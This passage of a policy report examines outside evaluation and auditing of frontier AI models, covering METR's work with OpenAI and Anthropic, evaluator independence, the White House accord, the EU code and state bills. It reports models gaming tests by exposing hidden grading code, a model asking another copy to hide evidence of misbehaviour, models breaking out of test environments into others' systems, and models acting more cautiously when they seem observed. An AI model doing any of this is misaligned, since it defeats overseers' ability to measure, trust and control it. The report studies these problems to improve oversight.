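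Coverage also varies by company. OpenAI and Anthropic have continuing relationships with evaluators. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them, and Meta, Mistral and xAI have been less consistent. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of a Chinese model before its release.

### What evaluators get to see

*Black-box* access is the lowest level. An evaluator can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, usually through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model). *Grey-box* access adds some view of the model's workings, such as its *chain of thought*, the notes it writes while reasoning towards an answer. *White-box* access includes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Evaluators may separately get what the survey calls *outside-the-box* access, which covers training data, internal documents and special versions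 of the model.

Safety evaluators need a version of the model without refusals to measure what information it can provide. A released model may refuse to help with a weapon but still contain the information needed to build one, and anyone who gets round the refusals can obtain it.

In January, most evaluators had only black-box access and rarely, if ever, saw a chain of thought. Access has since improved, at least for METR. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let it see raw chains of thought from their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents that companies use internally.

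Testing windows still rarely exceed a few weeks, and some last only days, whereas the FAA took almost a decade over the MAX 7. Evaluators also lose time to tight limits on query rates and to software faults that appear only after hours of testing. Sometimes the company updates the model during the test, so the earlier results describe a version that won't be released.

An evaluator with little testing time can compensate by relying on the company's own data. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, it gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and ten business days of API access. METR based its assessment mainly on the information from Anthropic and on what it already knew about earlier models, and used its own tests as a supplement (METR, 2026). This was a sensible use of ten days, but it left METR in a position similar to the FAA's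 on the 737 MAX, when the agency's engineers depended on what Boeing chose to write down.

### GPT-5.6 Sol, step by step

METR (2026) published a full account of its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June. OpenAI has released newer models since.

OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model, with its raw chain of thought, and to a "railfree" version, apparently one with fewer safeguards. It also supplied a setup guide for the software that runs the model as an agent, and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire. OpenAI's list of what it provided did not include the model's weights or training data.

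METR then tried to measure the model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The test consists of software tasks that a computer can mark. The attempt failed because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

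The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

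After its main test broke down, METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety policy. METR based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well have been right, but relying on OpenAI's scores made it less independent than METR's description of the work as an "independent external evaluation" might suggest to a casual reader.

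OpenAI also told METR about incidents during internal use, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared these incidents, since the same monitoring would probably catch something worse. If a later model seemed much better behaved, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thought a traditional test before release could not show whether this had happened, and that finding out would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

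OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. OpenAI and METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions or their tone because of this review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

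### How a company uses the result

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and told customers in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the evaluators METR and Frontier Design had tested the model before release. The system card published the same day included a summary of METR's findings. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.

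METR (2026) spent ten business days running five tasks to find out whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR said it was not trying to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies, or whether the model had particular alignment properties (roughly, whether it shares its developers' aims).

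Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that the company's internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It adds that "external testing produced findings consistent with this determination". Both statements can be true, since findings can be consistent with a claim without testing it, but someone who reads only the executive summary could easily take the second as confirmation of the first. Blackmore's chief executive used regulated firms' approval of his material in a similar way.

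METR was studying the same question at Anthropic in much greater depth when Opus 5.5 came out. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

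On those central figures, AI alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast, just short of the doubling in Anthropic's system card. The uncertainty is wide enough that the true figure could be above or below a doubling, and the two organisations may not have measured quite the same thing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

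METR published that view on 5 November, after Anthropic had issued system cards for Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. METR's opinion might not have changed any of those releases, since it agreed that the risk was low. But METR spent about eleven weeks inside the company reaching that opinion, and no evaluator has that long before a normal release.

### Contracts and redactions

AI companies usually negotiate a separate confidential contract with each evaluator. The contract sets what the evaluator may examine and publish, and regulators and the public rarely see its terms. METR describes some of its terms at the top of its reports, so those terms can be compared.

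| METR's work in 2026 | What it had to work with | The company's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | API access, raw chain of thought, a version with fewer safeguards, questionnaire answers | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | Ten business days of API access, during which it ran five tasks | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, and METR signed off on the result |
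| AI research at Anthropic, August to October | About eleven weeks with internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

The terms in the bottom row are the most useful because they show where something is missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic exercised its right to redact, removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

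That is a reasonable thing to protect, and METR's February-to-March pilot with four companies apparently lost little of importance to redaction. But when most of the best evidence is missing, outsiders have to trust METR's reading of it, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public can't see an auditor's files on a listed company either, but the PCAOB can, and no equivalent body inspects METR's files.

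Companies also have to trust evaluators with their secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public systems for weaknesses. It believed they had obtained no sensitive information. Incidents like these give companies a good reason to limit evaluators' access, but companies could also use them as an excuse.

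In December 2025, METR, SecureBio, Transluce, RAND, AVERI, Princeton HAL, the Collective Intelligence Project and Meridian Labs founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. The forum's first statement, AEF-1, could strengthen evaluators in negotiations, because an evaluator that turns down bad terms can point out that its peers would do the same, though this works only if they do refuse. Apollo Research and Irregular were not founding members, and neither was any AI company. A month after the forum's launch, Brundage and colleagues still described contracts as one-off and confidential, and METR's terms still varied between projects throughout 2026.

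### Who pays the evaluators

METR is the clearest example of an evaluator that refuses fees. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says it accepts no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments. Its funding comes mainly from foundations and individual donors, and it won't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute also supports METR, so the two aren't wholly separate checks on a company. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

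METR refuses fees but still raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. That is on a similar scale to the UK institute's annual funding, although METR's donors may spread their payments over several years.

METR accepts free *tokens*, the units of text by which AI companies measure and charge for use of their models. It discloses this and describes the amount as significant. Because METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, they are partly a gift to the organisation.

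Other evaluators do take companies' money. Brundage and colleagues say that philanthropy and payments from frontier AI companies generally fund the field, but they don't say which organisations receive which kind of funding. A reader who finds an evaluator's name in a system card often can't tell whether the company paid for the work. METR puts a note on independence at the top of its reports, and every evaluator could easily do the same.

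### Access as a form of payment

Brundage and colleagues point out that access to future models depends on a good relationship with the developer, so even an evaluator that takes no fee may be under implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardise that relationship. In the illustration at the start of this report, refusing payment would reduce the current fee, f, to zero. It wouldn't change v, the much larger value of future business, if the evaluator wants access to the company's next model.

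METR needs access to do much of its work, and donors presumably support it partly because it can get access to companies that others can't. One list of METR's reports on particular models has 15 entries up to September 2026. METR did 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The three it did without any company's involvement all covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR could also test an American company's model after release without the company's involvement, but it would lose early access to the model, the raw chain of thought and the version with fewer safeguards.

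An AI company also has more leverage over its evaluator than a listed company has over its auditor. A listed company that dismisses its auditor must find another, but an AI company can usually do without an evaluator. Evaluators also have few AI companies to work with. METR names five that it has worked with on risk assessments, so a quarrel with one would lose it a large share of the companies it works with. The audit firm BF Borgers, by comparison, had 168 public clients.

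METR also has an incentive to be strict, because companies want its name in their launch announcements, and the name would lose its value if METR became known for going easy on them. Easterbrook made the same argument about auditors' reputations. It is somewhat stronger for METR, because its donors are paying for candour and can stop funding it.

METR's record also suggests that an evaluator can criticise a company and keep its access. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of an Anthropic report. The report argued that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low, but METR did not think it adequately supported that conclusion. Three months later, Anthropic let METR's staff in for their eleven-week study, which led to the further disagreement over the early warning threshold.

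This is encouraging, but it involves one well-funded evaluator and one company that advertises its interest in safety. In both cases, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning but did not ask it to hold back a model. No evaluator is publicly known to have told a company not to release a model, so nobody knows whether one that did would keep its access. If a company had given a critic less time with the next model, or chosen another evaluator, the confidential contracts would probably hide it.

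### Reporting without a veto

No published agreement described here lets an outside evaluator delay or block a release. METR signs off only on the wording of its own summary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the companies that build these models, says its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate", and the companies decide when that is.

An evaluator's report might still influence a release if the company receives it early enough. METR's observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before Anthropic released the model. METR (2026) considered it a substantial step above the previous model on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Anthropic had time to respond if the findings had been worse. People outside the company could not have objected to them before release, because METR published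 its summary on release day, 9 November. METR's summary of its work on Opus 5.5 also came out on the day of that model's release.

Companies do change things in response to outside criticism. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers' work. By the time the review appeared, Anthropic had sent METR a revised assessment, and METR expected the public version to follow that revision. Twice in 2026, METR staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents, once at Anthropic and once, with a researcher from Redwood Research, at OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities both times. These exercises are closer to the back-checks in Gujarat than most evaluations are, because METR's staff tested the safeguards themselves instead of relying on the company's account.

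METR has argued since January 2025 that a model can be dangerous before release, while only its developer is using it, for example if somebody steals it or it acts against the developer's instructions. A veto over public release would not prevent these harms from a model that a company had been running internally for months.

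## The White House accord, the EU code and other calls for outside AI auditors

Six American companies have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 to examine how they keep their AI models under control. They first made the promise, without a date, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September. An auditor under the accord would study a company's safety controls, whereas METR and other evaluators usually study one model for a few days or weeks. The auditor's job is therefore closer to that of accountants who report on a listed company's internal controls.

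Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

### What the companies signed

The accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Under the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

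1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and after release. These should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
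4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and sees that the company deals with what they find.

The wording on hacking responds to real incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, after reaching the internet from a test environment. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents.

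A company that breaks the accord faces no penalty. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering this. The pledges were still voluntary in early December.

### The December deadlines

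The companies agreed dates on 3 December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
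| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for building technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | If possible, have a committee of independent directors meet to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The list does not name any auditors. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet its own deadline by signing a contract and not see a report for years. The board meeting is a goal rather than a requirement.

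It is also odd that the companies must hire auditors a month before they need any standards to audit against. An auditor hired early could object to weak standards before the company adopts them. But an auditor that helps write the standards will later judge its own work, which is one reason American law stops accountants from designing their audit clients' financial systems.

### The client would choose its own auditor

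Each company will choose its auditor. The accord puts no limit on changing auditors, so a company that dislikes one report can hire a different auditor for the next.

The accord doesn't mention payment. In the White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agree to "hire an external auditor", which suggests that they will pay. The September text allows "an auditor or evaluator", so a company could instead use an evaluator such as METR, which takes no fees. The accord therefore permits a better arrangement than the client-pays model but doesn't require it.

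The auditor's job is also narrow. The auditor will assess whether the company's controls are operating as the company intends, so a weak control can pass if it works as designed. It doesn't have to judge whether a particular model is safe to release, and the company can release a model without waiting for the audit.

The accord sets up no body like the PCAOB to check the auditor's work by reading its files. The board committee will receive the auditor's reports and may notice if they are poor. None of the four commitments requires the company to publish the findings, so outsiders may be unable to compare one company's audit with another's.

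The accord's best feature is that the auditor reports to independent directors as well as managers. Sarbanes-Oxley did something similar for company accounts, but it also gave those directors the power to appoint the auditor and set its fee. Under the accord, the executives whose controls are being audited could keep that power.

### Nobody has defined an AI audit

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, Desai (2026) welcomes the accord but objects that it doesn't specify who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence means, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. In one of her examples, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope and writes a favourable report, and customers mistake the report for an endorsement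 of the whole system.

Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships, and an independent review of auditors' work. The article discloses that her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments, so the firm would probably gain from rules that favoured accredited firms over small research groups. But she is right that the four commitments don't define these requirements. She doesn't propose stopping clients from choosing or paying their own auditors, which would suit her firm less well.

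The missing definitions partly reflect the state of the field. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Scientific American, September 2026), Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. It is also unclear which profession should do the work. Technical evaluators know how models behave and how people attack them, while accountants and security assessors know how to test whether a company follows its own procedures. Desai thinks an audit needs both kinds of expertise. The American accountants' professional body has started to combine them in a joint product with AIUC, a firm that certifies AI agents. The product pairs an established type of report on a company's security controls with technical tests that AIUC repeats every quarter. This could be a useful template for auditing AI agents that businesses buy, but it isn't designed for deciding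 whether a new frontier model is safe to release.

### The case for the accord

On the day of the signing, Vice President Vance said the administration prefers to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump compared the accord to "a constitution" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also quotes David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, as saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

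Huang argued that safety is how companies earn trust, and so doesn't conflict with innovation. Zuckerberg similarly stressed that the public needs confidence that the technology works as intended. This is the reputation argument that Easterbrook made about auditors. It has some force here, because a serious accident would hurt a company that sells AI to businesses. But customers will find it hard to tell a good audit from a bad one, so they may reward any company that has an auditor.

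A better argument for the accord is that it was quick. Nine weeks after signing it, the companies had deadlines, whereas legislators in California and New York spent much longer on compulsory audits and ended up without them. A voluntary scheme may also suit a field with no agreed audit method, since a law passed now might force everyone to use a bad one. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, but that means the companies being audited would write the standards for their own audits.

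Amodei signed but told reporters the accord was only "a start". On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, an internal team wouldn't be enough by itself, and the outside auditor and the board committee become more important. An auditor with access to staff might have heard about the warnings and taken them to the board.

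### Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside the company

Amodei had asked for something stronger in an essay published on 12 September. He urged AI companies to slow the improvement of their models, and proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies to verify that they were doing so. At Anthropic, these evaluators would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

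Krywko put the proposal to two sceptics. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, called it "extremely naive". He thinks access to people matters more than access to documents, and expects embedded auditors to make friends with the staff and find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called it "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both distrusted the right to redact.

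METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are a partial test of these worries. Its staff didn't seem to have been captured, since METR publicly disagreed with the company afterwards, but permanent evaluators might behave differently because eleven weeks is a short time in which to become captured. Anthropic's heavy redactions suggest that the worry about redaction is well founded.

An auditor with full access may still be testing a model that behaves differently during an audit. In August, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that frontier models responded differently to the same tasks when only the apparent user changed. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers and reasoned at greater length when the user seemed to work at an AI company. Some older models mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer models no longer do,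 so the change is harder to spot.

Unannounced back-checks avoided a similar problem at the factories in Gujarat. Chiodo wants to do much the same with AI by sampling what a model does when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that looking through random conversations doesn't help anticipate new problems. Both are probably right, since a sample of ordinary use would show whether the model behaves as it did in the tests, but it might not include any rare, dangerous requests.

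### The government's own tests

The US government also tests models before release, and the company neither chooses nor pays the tester. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the government body now called CAISI early access to their models. In May 2026, large technology companies agreed to share models with the government for national security reasons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. These agreements are separate from companies' contracts to supply AI to the Pentagon.

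On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine the most powerful models for national security risks for up to 30 days before launch, if companies agree. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, the main change before he signed was to shorten this window from the 90 days in an earlier draft. WIRED attributes the order to worries that models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 could help with cyberattacks. A national security memorandum followed on 6 June. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the two documents as a more cautious turn by an administration that began by scrapping its predecessor's AI rules.

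The order allows up to thirty days, or about 21 working days. That is roughly twice what METR had for Claude Opus 5.5, though the order sets no minimum. Government staff can also use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators may not have.

The order told officials to write a framework for these reviews, and they announced on 3 August that they had finished it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and sent edits, according to Politico reporting cited by Fortune (2026). On 4 August, the leading AI companies agreed to the arrangement at the White House. Fortune (2026) reported that day that the administration had no plans to publish the framework and that only companies that might take part would know the details. Smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy, according to a Fortune (2026) newsletter.

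There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A company could train its model to pass a test it had seen, and a description of a dangerous capability might help someone use it. These reasons don't apply to the rules about which models the government reviews, how long it has, and what happens when it finds a problem. Unless those rules are public, outsiders can't tell whether the government treats companies equally or whether a company has skipped the review.

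The review will also cover only closed models, which people can use only through the developer, according to an Axios report cited in TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). That exempts *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a developer can withdraw or change a closed model after release but can't take back an open one. It may make more sense as industrial policy, since American open models compete with Chinese ones that no American agency will review.

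The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, has the opposite worry, that reviews could become a form of licensing without legal safeguards. It wants mandatory disclosures, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override whenever the government tries to restrict a model. The concern is plausible because, earlier in 2026, the defence secretary labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it resisted demands to loosen its safeguards on military use of its models. A government tester doesn't depend on the company's fee, but it may want the company's product, and a company in a dispute with the government has reason to wonder whether a secret review will be fair.

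### The EU code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets a more precise duty to use outside evaluators than either the accord or the American order. The European Commission published it in July 2025 as a way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the Act either way. The code's safety chapter covers only models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations to have.

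A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test each such model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. The evaluators must know the risk, have experience testing models and keep information secure. The company must give them enough access, information and time, and the code gives 20 working days as an example of enough time for most tests. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission, which makes it harder to train the next model to pass the same tests.

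There are two exceptions:

- The company can skip outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has already been through the full process. The new model must score no higher on simple tests of the relevant capabilities, and the company must have no reason to think it brings new dangers.
- The company can go ahead without outside evaluators if it looked early for qualified ones, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and couldn't appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

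The first exception is sensible for minor updates but shouldn't cover a company's most capable new model. The second is more worrying because there are so few evaluators that a company might search honestly and find none available. It also gives companies little reason to help the field grow. The accord could worsen the shortage if six companies all hire auditors from the same small group in December.

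Under the code, as under the accord, the company appoints its own evaluators, but it has to explain its choices to a regulator. Before releasing a model, it sends the Commission's AI Office a report that includes any available reports from outside evaluators and its reasons for choosing those evaluators. If it used none, it must show that one of the exceptions applied. The AI Office could therefore notice a company that kept changing evaluators or never found any. The UK's FCA has no comparable information about the clients of its approvers.

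After release, companies also agree to give suitable outside evaluators free access to the model for research, including its chain of thought and a version with few safeguards. They agree not to retaliate against evaluators for publishing what they find, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. Evaluators could then get access without being the company's chosen partner, which would help with the problem of companies using access as a reward, but only after release.

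The AI Office doesn't approve models, so the code creates no sign-off. But the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models after release. The AI Act gives it this power from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act requires companies to test models with systemic risk but doesn't require them to use outside testers, so a company that hasn't signed the code can try to comply another way.

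Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU code in 2025, and xAI signed only its safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta has since signed the White House accord, which no regulator enforces. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the accord.

### California's private verifiers

California has twice come close to requiring audits. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, at one stage required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. Since January 2026, the law has required large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they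 must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but they do not have to use any.

The state is still working out how to apply the law. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that the state's choices will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. Disclosure may encourage companies to use evaluators, because a blank entry looks bad, but it won't reveal much about the quality of the evaluation.

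Senator Jerry McNerney introduced another Californian bill, SB 813, in 2025. It would have let the state's attorney general license private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and in the original version it would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or damage to property. A later version called the private bodies *independent verification organisations* and put a new state commission in charge of them.

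The idea draws on *regulatory markets*, which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed in 2019. Under their proposal, government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to compete at finding good ways to achieve them. Competition should produce better methods faster than a government agency could, and licensing should stop the regulators from competing by being lenient.

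How well this works depends on the licence. Under SB 813, the attorney general could have withdrawn a verifier's licence if it ignored its own plan, lost its independence from the industry, or certified a model that went on to cause serious harm. Losing the licence would have been a real penalty, and the verifier would have had to explain its methods before getting one. But developers would still have picked the verifier, as clients do under the UK gateway, and a certificate would have been worth money to them in court. A lenient verifier would have been worth paying for even if no customer trusted its judgment, which is the problem Partnoy identified with credit ratings. The families of people hurt by a certified model would have borne part of the cost of a bad certificate.

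SB 813 stalled in the Senate's appropriations committee and has not become law. Fathom, a nonprofit that supported it, has promoted independent verification organisations to legislators in other states.

### New York's RAISE Act

An early version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have required each large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53, and the agreed version does not require an audit. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

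The Act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, to oversee these companies. The office will be a public body with its own staff, so it may do some of the checking that private auditors would have done. It could also ask a company for details of the auditor it hired under the White House accord, though the Act doesn't require the company to hire one.

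Federal policy makes stronger state laws less likely. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and attach conditions to some federal funding for states that have such laws. A state that required audits now might have to defend the requirement against the administration that asked companies to accept audits voluntarily. The RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the deadline for the six companies to hire their auditors.

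## What the cases share and how an AI release sign-off could be built

AI developers in the United States don't yet need a sign-off before they release a model. The table compares the older schemes with the White House accord on who chooses the approver, who pays it, what it approves, who checks it and what consequences it faces for a wrong approval.

| Scheme | Who chooses the approver | Who pays | What the approval covers | Who checks the approver | Cost of a wrong approval |
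|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK investment adverts | The client | Usually the client | The advert's content | The FCA, mostly after complaints until 2024, with reports and occasional reviews since | FCA enforcement or loss of permission, though the FCA took no action over Blackmore's adverts |
| Credit ratings | The issuer | The issuer | The chance of repayment | The SEC, which can check procedures but not the ratings themselves | Settlements of over $2.2 billion, years later |
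| American company audits | Independent directors | The company | Whether the accounts are fair in all material respects | The PCAOB, by reading some of the files | Fines, bans and lawsuits |
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Pollution readings | Hardly anyone | Loss of certification, on paper |
| Gujarat, reformed system | Researchers, by lottery | A central pool | Pollution readings | A second team that repeated 20% of readings | Lower pay, from the second year |
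| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing | Boeing, through salaries | Whether parts of the aircraft met safety rules | An FAA office with 24 engineers | Removal by the FAA, which was rare |
| AI companies under the accord | The company | Probably the company | Whether its controls work as intended | Nobody outside the company | None stated |

In every row except Gujarat's reformed system, the client or its own board chooses the approver. Future business seems to matter more to approvers than the current fee. Enron's auditors considered how much the account might grow, and Italian town auditors were more lenient when they could hope for a second term. The approvals also tended to cover less than the people relying on them thought, and those responsible for checking the approvers usually found problems late.

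But the schemes did not all fail for the same reason. Blackmore's investors seem to have been harmed more by a narrow standard than by a bought approval, and the FAA lacked information about the 737 MAX. So what the approver must check and what information it gets matter as much as who pays it.

### How deep an audit goes

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine an AI company as a whole, because a careful audit of the flagship model can miss a riskier one that the company uses only internally. They also propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to indicate how far readers can trust an audit's conclusion.

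| Level | What the auditor gets | Duration | Rough cost | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | API access to several versions and some non-public information | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible in January 2026 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access, internal safety documents and staff interviews | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
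| AAL-3, high | White-box access and authority to examine anything | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks designed to catch deliberate deception | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assumed that heavy investment would come soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests but still assumes the company isn't trying to deceive it.

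AAL-3 requires someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. The two lower levels have no such rule, so the audits that Brundage and colleagues recommend for now could still use the client-pays model. They list alternatives, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy and payments from business customers. They say insurers and regulators deserve particular attention but choose none of the options, because there is little evidence on how well any of them works. They asked for urgent research and for progress by the end of 2026. That deadline has now arrived, and Stan reports that six companies are hiring their own auditors.

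Two of the paper's contributors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which might gain if insurers paid for audits. It also helps fund AVERI, the institute Brundage runs to promote independent audits, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. AVERI has also accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies. These ties don't make the proposals wrong, but they show how hard it is to find experts with no stake in the field.

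### A compulsory fund

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends a law that makes AI companies pay into a fund in advance, on a sliding scale. An administrator would choose and pay the evaluators, and neither the companies nor the evaluators would help govern the fund. Evaluators would be paid as they finished agreed stages of work, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

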